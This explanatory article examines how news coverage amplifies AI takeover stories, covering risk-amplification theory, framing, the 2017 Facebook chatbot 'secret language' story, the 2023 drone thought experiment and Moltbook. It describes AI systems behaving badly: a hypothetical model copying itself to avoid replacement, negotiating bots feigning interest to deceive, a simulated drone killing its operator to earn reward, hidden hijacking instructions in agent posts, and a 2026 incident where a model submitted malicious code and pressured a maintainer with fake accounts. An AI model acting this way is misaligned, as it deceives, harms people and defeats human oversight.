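# Media amplification of AI takeover stories and public fear of AI

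## How news of a danger becomes public fear

A takeover story is any account, factual or speculative, in which artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control and dominates or destroys humanity. Such stories reach the public when, for example, a laboratory publishes an odd test result, a famous scientist gives a warning, or an employee leaves an AI company and explains why. Some are false, like the 2017 story that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing a secret language. Critics say the coverage frightens people about something that may never happen and distracts them from harms AI already causes. Others think the danger is real and the public should hear about it. Research on news and risk can settle part of this disagreement, though probably not the part people care about most.

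*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The term would cover a single system that outdid the best people at chemistry, military planning, contract law and persuasion, but not a chess program that beats every grandmaster and can do nothing else. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, makes a similar distinction in its press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It contrasts "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education with smarter-than-human AI designed to replace people.

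*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an *existential risk* as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom wrote that a world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but that humanity could eventually recover, so it falls outside the definition. An AI that permanently took control of the world's governments would meet the definition even if nobody died.

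*Near-term harms*, which some studies call immediate risks, are harms AI does now or could soon do, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, misinformation and job loss. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites press reports that police in the United States wrongfully arrested an eight-months-pregnant woman after face-recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

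### The social amplification model

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased public opposition to nuclear power. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but that calculation could not explain the reaction to Three Mile Island.

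This explanation draws on communications theory, in which a source sends a message through transmitters to a receiver. Each transmitter strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others and passes on the changed version. "Amplification" in this sense includes weakening as well as strengthening.

The process starts with a signal: an accident, a leaked document, a new study, anything that tells people something about a danger.

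News of a danger then passes through relays, or "amplification stations", which include scientists, government agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and friends. Each station picks a few signals out of many, interprets them and passes them on. Kasperson and colleagues named four properties of the information that can raise concern. A large volume of reports can do it, whether or not they are accurate. So can dispute, since experts who contradict each other leave the public wondering whether anyone understands the hazard. Drama has a powerful effect, as when people heard during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Symbols can also raise concern, such as the mushroom cloud that many people associate with nuclear energy. Reassurance does not obviously reverse these effects. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom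 Kasperson and colleagues cite, thought it much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

People who hear the news cannot work through every risk, so they use rules of thumb, check with those around them and consider what an event may mean for the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, but a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal if people take it to mean that nobody has the system under control. Kasperson and colleagues listed officials resigning "in conscience" among the events with high "signal value", and thought the public would probably conclude that the managers were hiding the risks.

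News of a danger can also have wider consequences, such as falling sales, higher insurance costs and new government rules. "The Social Amplification of Risk" compares these to ripples in a pond. The ripples can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated, until worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. The ripples can also change the danger itself. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

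Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, call the model a framework, not a theory, and report the objection that nobody can test it and that it can at most describe events afterwards. Parts of it do seem testable. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people. As people retold it, the message became shorter and less accurate, and the risk it described grew. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues also add social media to the list of stations, and they complain that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how it changes people's perception of risk.

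### Agenda-setting and framing

Communication researchers have two further ideas about what happens between the newsroom and the reader.

*Agenda-setting* is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 US presidential election. They asked the voters what the key issues were and compared the answers with the coverage in the newspapers, magazines and newscasts that served them. The correlation between the media's emphasis on the main issues and the voters' own ranking was +.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is very high, but the published breakdown names only five issues, and a near-perfect match is easier to get with so few. McCombs and Shaw warned that the correlation did not prove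 agenda-setting. Editors may follow their readers, or both may follow events. Researchers later used experiments to test for cause, as in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*.

Agenda-setting, if it works, changes an issue's *salience*, or how high it ranks among a person's concerns. Salience differs from belief, since someone who thinks an AI catastrophe quite likely may hardly ever think about it, while someone who thinks it very unlikely may bring it up every week. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

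Framing a issue means stressing some aspects of it over others, which shapes how readers interpret it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. He illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. When the experimenters described that same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

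*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) lists four frames that Gilardi and colleagues proposed for AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that developers should push ahead as fast as they can. Suppose an AI model does something in a test that its instructions forbade. In an existential-risk frame, the problem is loss of control and the remedy may be a halt. In an immediate-risk frame, the problem is a faulty product and the remedy is to hold the company liable. An accelerationist writer would call it a bug and recommend more engineering. Articles using these three frames could all be accurate in every sentence. Entman cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody.

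News coverage probably matters more when people have few other sources of information. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that the media influence opinion on an issue more when people seldom experience it themselves and when it has been prominent for only a short time. Zucker found effects for pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not for unemployment or the cost of living, which people notice on their own. *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception* applies similar reasoning to Covid-19, a disease that people at first knew mostly from the news.

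Zucker's account has conflicting implications for AI. People can learn from using a chatbot that its answers are sometimes wrong, but not whether a far more capable system would stay under human control, so they depend on what others tell them about takeover. But AI has been prominent in the news for several years, and by Zucker's reasoning each further year of prominence should weaken the media's influence on public opinion about it.

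### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield tests an AI model that orders stock for warehouses. In one trial out of 200, the model copies its own files to a second server after the testers tell it that they will replace it. The signal is this result, which the engineers put on page 31 of a long report.

A researcher elsewhere posts a picture of page 31, and a reporter writes it up as "AI tries to save itself from deletion". The other 199 trials are already missing from the story. The volume of coverage grows as forty outlets run it, and a dispute starts when a professor calls the result alarming and Larkfield calls it a bug. One site speculates that the next copy could spread across the internet, and nearly all the outlets use a picture of a robot with red eyes. The coverage frames the event as self-preservation, which makes the model the culprit and implies that the remedy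 is to stop building such systems. A different reporter might have written about a firm that carelessly gave a stock-ordering program access to a second server.

A reader called Ines sees the story four times in two days, then hears it again from her brother-in-law. She has no way to judge the test. A month earlier, she would have told a pollster that her main concerns were rent and hospital waiting times. Now she would add AI, an effect called agenda-setting. She may also have come to think a catastrophe is more likely. That is a change of belief, which a poll needs a separate question to measure. Then a Larkfield engineer resigns, and Ines concludes that the company is hiding something.

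Two retailers cancel their contracts, a legislator announces hearings, and a firm that sells unrelated AI software to hospitals loses a sale. Larkfield tightens its security, which reduces the risk of an accident, but its competitors stop publishing their test results, which may increase it.

In all this time nobody has found out whether page 31 described a trivial glitch or an early sign of something terrible.

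### Four separate claims

People who object to takeover stories often claim that the stories get heavy coverage, that coverage raises fear, that the fear is out of proportion to the danger, and that it crowds out other concerns. Any of these claims could be true even if the next is false.

To test whether AI takeover stories get heavy coverage, researchers can do a content analysis, coding a large body of news texts by fixed rules and counting what they find. They have to say whether they are comparing takeover stories with all AI news or with all news. Broad categories can also make the counts misleading. Allaham and colleagues sorted reported harms from the news of six countries into seven types. One type, safety failures and limitations of AI systems, included both warnings of human extinction and complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily, so its total is not a count of takeover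 stories. Measuring tone doesn't solve this problem. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a global study in which most AI headlines were neutral and the rest were more often negative than positive, but a negative headline may be about layoffs.

The cleanest test of whether coverage raises fear is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people different material to read and compare their answers. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, ran one with 491 people, using a scenario about asking an AI for health advice. Participants who read about risks perceived more risk than those who read about benefits. On average, though, the two groups did not differ in their attitude to using the AI or their intention to use it, so whether a study finds an effect may depend on which reaction it measures. Measuring how long an effect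 lasts requires following opinion over time. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh that did this for genetically modified food. Perceived risk rose with media attention and seemed to fall again as attention faded, but people's opinion of the food's benefits stayed low for at least a year.

It is much harder to show that public fear is disproportionate, because that requires measuring the danger as well as the fear. Smoking and car crashes have death statistics, but AI takeover has never happened, so there are none for it. Researchers can compare the public's ratings with those of experts, as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) does, but a gap shows only that the two groups differ, and experts also disagree with one another on this subject. Fear also depends on values. Many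 people dread a small chance of an enormous catastrophe more than a frequent minor accident with the same expected toll, and that is not obviously a mistake. Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is any "true" risk to compare with a "distorted" one, although critics accused them of treating the experts' view as correct and the public's as the distortion. The denial seems too strong here, because although public opinion may change how people build and govern AI, whether a given system would kill everyone depends on the system itself.

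The distraction hypothesis holds that fear of AI takeover crowds out other concerns. Kasperson and colleagues more or less assumed this for risks in general, writing that repeated stories "of course" direct attention to some problems and away from competing ones. The hypothesis is plausible because attention is limited, but worry may not be. A person alarmed about superintelligence could easily become more alarmed about deepfakes too. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to give some people a takeover story and others something else, then ask both groups about near-term harms, or check whether concern about those harms falls when takeover coverage rises.

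### Amplification and real danger

People and organizations that relay news can amplify a true report as readily as a false one, so amplification is not evidence that a danger is unreal. Amplification is also not arbitrary. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, linked the amount of amplification to characteristics of the risks themselves. This link does not show that the public's reaction was proportionate to the danger.

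The media and the public can also underreact to a danger. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious, well-documented hazards that drew little public interest. In a later example, a study summarised in the 2022 review, Cantor and colleagues concluded that a muted public response to mounting warning signs before 2011 allowed the American opioid crisis to grow into a national emergency. They found the amplification model useful for organising that history but not for judging whether society had responded appropriately.

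Studies of AI news coverage have reached different conclusions. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites one study in which news stressed AI's benefits and played down its risks, and another in which news often portrayed AI as something to fear, autonomous and beyond human control. Coverage probably varies by topic. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so, although news articles were closer to neutral. The risks mentioned were mostly wrong or biased information. Fewer than 3% of the news articles explained that these models generate their answers, which is the main reason they can confidently give false information about a person's medication.

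## False and misleading stories about AI systems

Something close to the Larkfield example happened in the summer of 2017. Researchers at Facebook published a paper about teaching chatbots to bargain, and less than seven weeks later news outlets in Britain, the United States, India and Australia were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI for inventing its own language. Many of the articles survive with their dates, so readers can trace roughly where each false detail entered the story.

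### The bargaining experiment

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set out to build a bot that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. They used a simple game in which two players exchange messages to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls that both can see. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth. The whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player, but the lists differ and are drawn up so that the players cannot both score 10. When one player declares a deal, both separately state what they think it is. They get nothing if their answers conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

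One game in the paper had a book, a hat and three balls. For the human player, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2. For the bot, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The bot asked for the book and the hat. The human refused and offered everything except the book, which would have given the human 3 points and the bot 4. The bot repeated its demand. The human checked that this meant getting all the balls, then agreed, and the bot scored 10 and the human 6. Both did better than they would have under the human's offer, though holding out won't always have that result.

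In another game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. The bot first asked for everything except the ball. When the human objected, it gave up the books, kept the hats and scored 10. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this, in which a bot asked for something worthless to it and later "compromised" by conceding it. They wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. This finding could reasonably worry a reader, but it did not make the headlines.

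Lewis and colleagues trained the bots in two stages. They first collected 5,808 games between people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where players earned 15 cents a game plus a five-cent bonus for a top score. The bots learned from these games to predict, word by word, what a person would type next. This made them fluent, but they gave in too easily when negotiating. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a bot played thousands of practice games against another bot and the training strengthened the habits that won it more points.

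### Why the bots drifted from English

The reward worked on single words. In simplified form, the word at position $t$ in a conversation $T$ words long received a credit of

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the bot's score in that game, $\mu$ is its average score so far, and $\gamma$, which Lewis and colleagues set at 0.95, gives more credit to words near the end. Suppose a bot that averages 6 points wins 8. Its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 0.7. Training then makes all these words more likely in similar situations. If the bot had won only 4 points, the credits would have been negative and the same words would have become less likely.

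The formula has no term for English, so a message that repeats "to me" nine times earns as much as a polite sentence if both lead to the same deal. This hardly matters with a human partner, because gibberish would usually end in no deal and no points. But if the partner is a bot that is also learning, the two can move away from English together. If one bot happens to repeat a word in a game that goes well, it becomes more likely to do so again. The other bot, learning from the same games, becomes more likely to reply in a way that closes the deal. After enough games, the bots may reach deals using messages that a person couldn't understand. This is *language drift*, in which AI agents' messages move away from human language when developers reward the agents for results and not for speaking naturally.

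Lewis and colleagues saw this drift when they let both bots learn. To prevent it, they froze one bot, so that the learner always practised against an unchanging partner that imitated people. They also gave the learner one update based on the human conversations after every four based on points. The drift nearly disappeared. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 after the reward training, and the researchers noted that even this rise could reflect a change in bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

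The researchers then tested the bots on people who had been led to expect a human partner and who mostly didn't notice they were negotiating with a bot. The best bot averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2, counting failed negotiations as zero. It reached a deal in only 57% of its games, compared with 76.5% for the bot that only imitated people. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

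Other researchers soon looked for better ways to train a bargaining bot with rewards without making its English worse. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) separates the decision about what to offer from the choice of words, so that the reward can change the offers without affecting the wording. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) has a similar aim, but the model learns its own set of possible moves.

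The same problem appeared later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct answers. The model's written reasoning began to mix languages, and DeepSeek responded much as Facebook had, by adding a reward for keeping to one language. Readable reasoning is useful to developers who use it to check what a model is doing.

### How the story changed as it spread

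The first embellishment came from Facebook. Lewis and colleagues had written that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017, *Deal or no deal*, has almost the same sentence but adds "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". It also says the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". The post described nothing like an AI takeover, but journalists were far more likely to read it than the paper.

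Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic* noticed the sentence. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), posted on 16 June, quotes LaFrance's article, which describes the "buried line" as a "remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Four days later LaFrance published a second article, which Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reprints. It included a conversation between two bots, Bob and Alice, that was not in the paper. Bob's messages were variations on "i can i i everything else", and Alice's were variations on "balls have zero to me to me to me". Almost every later article used these lines.

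LaFrance's second article was fairly careful. LaFrance explained that the researchers had changed the model because they wanted bots that could talk to Facebook's users, and asked a linguist, Mark Liberman, whether the messages were a language at all. Liberman posted his full answers on Language Log in *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He reasoned that the word "language" was acceptable because people call the ones and zeros inside a computer "machine language", but that what the bots produced was probably nothing like a new human language. He called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and offered to bet a substantial sum that it would leave no descendants in ten years.

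The next version came from Co.Design, the design site of the business magazine *Fast Company*, on 14 July, under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" The article included the crucial condition, quoting Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Snopes, the American fact-checking site, later praised the piece for its lack of dystopian fear-mongering. But the article called a choice about training a "mistake in programming" and described the bots as perhaps the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet. It also described the method as a "generative adversarial network", a different technique that Lewis and colleagues had not used. The most important change may be the question in the headline, because it presented a routine adjustment as a decision about whether to let AI go on. Slashdot's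 *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* opens with the article's own summary, in which researchers realised that their bots were chattering in a new language and "then they stopped it".

The story received fairly little attention for the next two weeks. Interest then picked up again, perhaps because Elon Musk and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were quarrelling in public about the dangers of AI.

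Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* put the shutdown in the headline and explained the missing reward in the text. Near the end, it also said of AI languages in general that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether they could enable machines to overrule their operators. On 28 July, EE Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017) condensed the article into a few lines under the same headline. It omitted the missing reward and said the researchers shut the system down because "it prompted concerns we could lose control of AI", apparently turning the general remark about the future into the researchers' motive. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017), published the same day, gave a different motive, saying that someone pulled the plug because the AI was so good at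 its job.

The Indian coverage shows how little outlets checked the story. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI*, a reprint of an investigation by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces most of it to a single wire agency, IANS. IANS had relied on a Tech Times report of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July. Inquisitr had taken the Bob and Alice lines from Co.Design and compared the bots to Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times wrote that Facebook pulled the plug "because things got out of hand", and FactorDaily repeated those words to its Indian readers. IANS also got the date wrong, placing the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. Each outlet in this chain relied on a published source rather than on someone who had worked on the experiment.

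On Monday, 31 July, BGR reported in *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system" because nobody understood how or why the bots were communicating. The article referred to "the events of this weekend", but the researchers had dealt with the bots' drift from English before they published the paper in June. Batra had already told Co.Design, for its 14 July article, that the bots drifted because they were not rewarded for using English.

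The Independent's first version of the story, excerpted that day in *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (Kirkpatrick, 2017), began by saying that Facebook had "shut down two artificial intelligences". On 1 August, TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) repeated this for American readers. Its picture caption gave the true reason for the shutdown, which was that Facebook wanted the programs to speak to humans and not to each other in code. Readers who saw only the headline on social media would have missed this.

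Television and tabloids dramatised the story of Facebook's chatbots, Bob and Alice. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, the *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The *Sun* illustrated its story with androids, although Bob and Alice were text programs. *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* (McKay, 2017) mentions a British tabloid that quoted a robotics professor as saying similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. The professor may well have been right, but the quotation gave an expert's authority to a story about chatbots.

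The "shutdown" story was partly true. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that when the bots stopped using English words as people do, "we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. The project continued. Nothing the researchers wrote or told reporters mentions panic, the detail that made the story worth telling.

### The rebuttal and the story's afterlife

On the evening of 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post that Netimperative reproduced at length. Batra wrote that AI agents inventing their own languages may sound alarming to outsiders, but that researchers had published on the subject for decades. Batra also argued that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI, because otherwise every researcher who stopped a job on a machine would be shutting down AI.

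Other journalists quickly helped correct the story. McKay's article appeared in Gizmodo the same day, and the BBC's followed on 1 August, now available as Citi FM's *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017). The next day, The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported that the whole wave of British headlines was based on one blog post from June. Facebook seems not to have responded as a company, since BOOM found no official statement.

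The debunkers made mistakes too. The BBC wrote that the researchers had programmed the bots to experiment with language to see how it affected their dominance in the discussion, but the paper contains nothing of the kind. Several debunkers and some of the earlier reports presented the gibberish as an efficient shorthand, which may also be an embellishment. Lewis and colleagues did not decode any of it or measure its efficiency. Batra's well-known example, that saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item, was hypothetical. The published evidence for a shorthand is a Facebook spokesperson's statement to LaFrance that such conversations sometimes ended in a deal. In the conversation itself, Alice repeats nearly the same line six times and the two don't seem to make progress.

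Some of the reassurance also went too far. Lewis told Snopes that letting AI systems develop languages was not dangerous, because AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". The language drift fits that argument poorly, since the bots pursued the points that the researchers rewarded and abandoned the English that the researchers wanted but had not rewarded. Batra made roughly the same point in a post, noting that agents will "often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". Much of the technical worry about more capable AI concerns this gap between what developers reward and what they want. The gap was harmless and easy to fix with Bob and Alice, so the panic story was still false, but the debunkers tended to wrongly treat its falsity as proof that there was nothing to worry about.

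The corrections did not reach every reader or outlet. The Independent rewrote its article and added a note at the end explaining that Facebook abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the work required, and not out of fear, "as has been reported elsewhere". Someone who read the first version on 31 July would have seen the note only by returning to the article and scrolling to the end. BGR's article still had no correction note in September 2026. A copy on Fox News, *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (Wehner, 2017), is dated 26 September 2017, eight weeks after Batra's post. Business Standard ran an IANS report that quoted Batra's complaint about irresponsible coverage but also repeated that researchers had reportedly shut the systems down.

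Batra had foreseen some of this and declined to link to particular articles "for fear of continuing this cycle of quotes taken out of context".

The story returned in July 2021, when a batch of social media posts claimed that Facebook had been forced to shut down two AI "robots" for talking in their own language. Sorokopud (2021) checked these posts in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*. They gained hundreds of interactions, few compared with 2017, and many had pictures of frightening robots. Scholars have also used the episode as an example of how people talk about AI. *If software is narrative*, an article about the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, opens with it.

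None of this measures how many people who believed the false version ever saw a true one. The best direct evidence comes from politics. In 2018, Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined a survey with records of Americans' web browsing during the 2016 presidential campaign and reported that fact-checks of fake news almost never reached the people who had read it. Corrections of the Facebook story may have reached somewhat more of its readers, since large outlets such as the BBC published debunkings within a day or two, and one of the papers that had spread the story corrected it. Still, the false story is more fun to share than a debunking, and the people who click on "No, Facebook did not panic" probably include many who already doubted the story.

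### The drone that attacked its operator

The Facebook story had an accurate source and was distorted in the retelling, but a 2023 story about a military drone was wrong at its source. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, and the society published a summary on its website. Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying the sites, he said, and when the operator's refusals kept it from earning them, it killed the operator. After the testers trained it not to do that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to hold it back.

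The story spread worldwide at the beginning of June. It came from a named officer whose job was directly relevant, had a respectable host and described a plausible mechanism. An Air Force spokesperson then told the news site *Insider* that the service had run no such simulation, and the society added a statement from Hamilton admitting that he had misspoken. He said the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

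Reporters who repeated Hamilton's first account quoted their source correctly, so checking their articles against the society's summary would have revealed no error. They needed to ask the Air Force for a record of the test. Hamilton's last point still holds, though. A drone that loses points whenever its operator says no can score higher by getting rid of the operator, just as bots that earn points only for deals gain nothing by speaking English. A thought experiment can show that a reward is badly designed, but not that a machine has ever responded to one by attacking somebody. The story was news only because it claimed that this had happened.

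### Moltbook

By 2026, AI agents could send messages, use software and post online without a person approving each step. Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit, drew wide attention at the end of January. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, and humans could only watch. Some agents appeared to discuss setting up encrypted channels that people could not read. Kahn (2026) collected headlines about the forum in a *Fortune* article, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. One science website announced that a social network for AI was threatening a "total purge" of humanity, and a technology site reported that an AI was calling on others to invent a secret language.

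Much of the evidence proved unreliable when someone checked it. A researcher traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Those three posts were the ones that had frightened people, but the share of the rest of the forum that humans wrote or dictated is unknown. An agent's owner can tell it what to post about, and Batra told Kahn it was unclear how much prompting had gone into particular posts. The agents also read each other's posts. Once one had posted about robot consciousness, others responded to it, and more posts on the theme followed.

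Kahn argues that even the genuine posts had a different cause from the drift of 2017, when Bob and Alice changed how they wrote because training rewarded the results. The agents on Moltbook ran on finished language models that learned nothing from their posts. Such models produce text that is likely given their training data, which includes a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines and many forum posts by people asking to continue in private. Kahn also writes that reinforcement learning plays only a tiny part in training these models, which probably understated its role even then. The argument holds without that claim, because a model that isn't learning can't discover on Moltbook that secrecy is rewarded. The models may still have picked up some tendency towards secrecy in training, which posts on a forum could neither prove nor rule out.

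Batra suspected that the models' training data included coverage of the Facebook experiment. "At this point, we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," Batra told Kahn. If so, a false story about chatbots with a secret language helped to produce chatbots that wrote about wanting one, and journalists then reported that output as news. The suspicion is plausible but hard to test. Kahn also repeats the claim that the 2017 bots' shorthand was an efficient code, and translates one of Bob's lines into English.

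Moltbook did have dangers, but the purge headlines gave readers a poor idea of them. The agents could take real actions on their owners' computers. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them, and the security company Wiz found an unprotected database containing 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. Kahn also concedes that imitating a plot becomes harder to distinguish from carrying one out when an agent has access to real tools. An agent that copies a science-fiction villain's behaviour as well as its dialogue could do damage without intending to.

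### Telling the stories apart

False stories about AI can be compared with a documented incident from July 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute's October 2026 report, states that no harm resulted. It also states that when researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person. In its own assessment, published the same month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

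Asking whether the event had happened would have been enough to expose the drone story. In the Facebook story, the bots really had stopped using normal English and the researchers really had stopped the experiment, but the coverage distorted these facts by leaving out the conditions, above all that the researchers had not rewarded English and wanted bots that could talk to people. A reporter would have needed to ask what the training rewarded, when this took place and what the researchers did next, all of which was explained in a free paper of about ten pages. Stories about Moltbook usually left out who or what had caused an agent to write a post, and often nobody could have established that by the time the article was due.

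An article can also be both misleading and false. BGR's quoted real lines from the bots but didn't mention the reward, and it reported a panic that never happened. Readers who looked up the lines would have found they were real, and might then have been more inclined to believe the rest.

The Mythos reports are better evidence mainly because other people can challenge them. They identify the model and the test, and the institute repeated the scenario instead of relying on one striking transcript. The developer confirmed the incident and criticised its own model, despite having strong reasons to play the incident down. The developer and the institute could still miss the same problems, or leave out something embarrassing to both.

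Knowing the conditions made the 2017 story less frightening, but it can also make a story more frightening. The Mythos test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence about how the model behaves for ordinary customers. However, the replays make it harder to dismiss the attack as a simple misunderstanding about whether the target was real. A journalist who didn't mention that the safeguards were off could make the incident sound like something any user might set off by accident, while one who left out the replays could make it sound like a confused program in a laboratory exercise.

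## How warnings by prominent people become news

A famous person's warning takes much less work to report than the Mythos test, where a reporter had to find out which safeguards were off and what the testers did afterwards. The speech is the only event the reporter needs to cover, and an article that quotes it correctly is accurate even if the speaker is wrong. The speaker's name attracts readers, and a good speaker also provides a line that can be used as the headline. Somebody will usually disagree, which gives the reporter a conflict to write about.

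At an aerospace event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, Elon Musk said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." According to TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling*, he answered questions for more than an hour about electric cars, Mars colonies and high-speed transport, and spent only seconds on AI.

### Musk and Hawking in 2014

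Musk was more tentative about AI than the headlines suggested. Live Science's *Elon Musk* quotes his answer at length. "If I were to guess" at the biggest existential threat, he said of AI, "it's probably that". He was also "increasingly inclined" to think that there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". Live Science's headline left out the "guess" and the "probably" and called AI humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat". The headline of International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* also compared AI with two other frightening things in the news, neither of which appears in the answer Live Science quoted.

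TechNewsWorld put the call for regulation near the top of its story. A short *TIME* article based on a *Washington Post* report, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014), did not mention it until the second-last sentence.

Stephen Hawking's best-known warning came less than six weeks later, also in answer to a question about something else. The BBC had asked the physicist about his new speech system, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. He replied, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". He meant a machine that matched or surpassed people and then redesigned itself ever faster. He said the primitive AI that existed so far had already proved very useful. The BBC's headline omits "full", so people who read only the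 headline could have thought Hawking feared AI in general, including the software he used to speak.

The BBC balanced Stephen Hawking's warning with the views of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and thought people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". The article presents Carpenter as less gloomy, and he was betting on a good outcome. But he also said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them, so he and Hawking disagreed less than the article's format implied.

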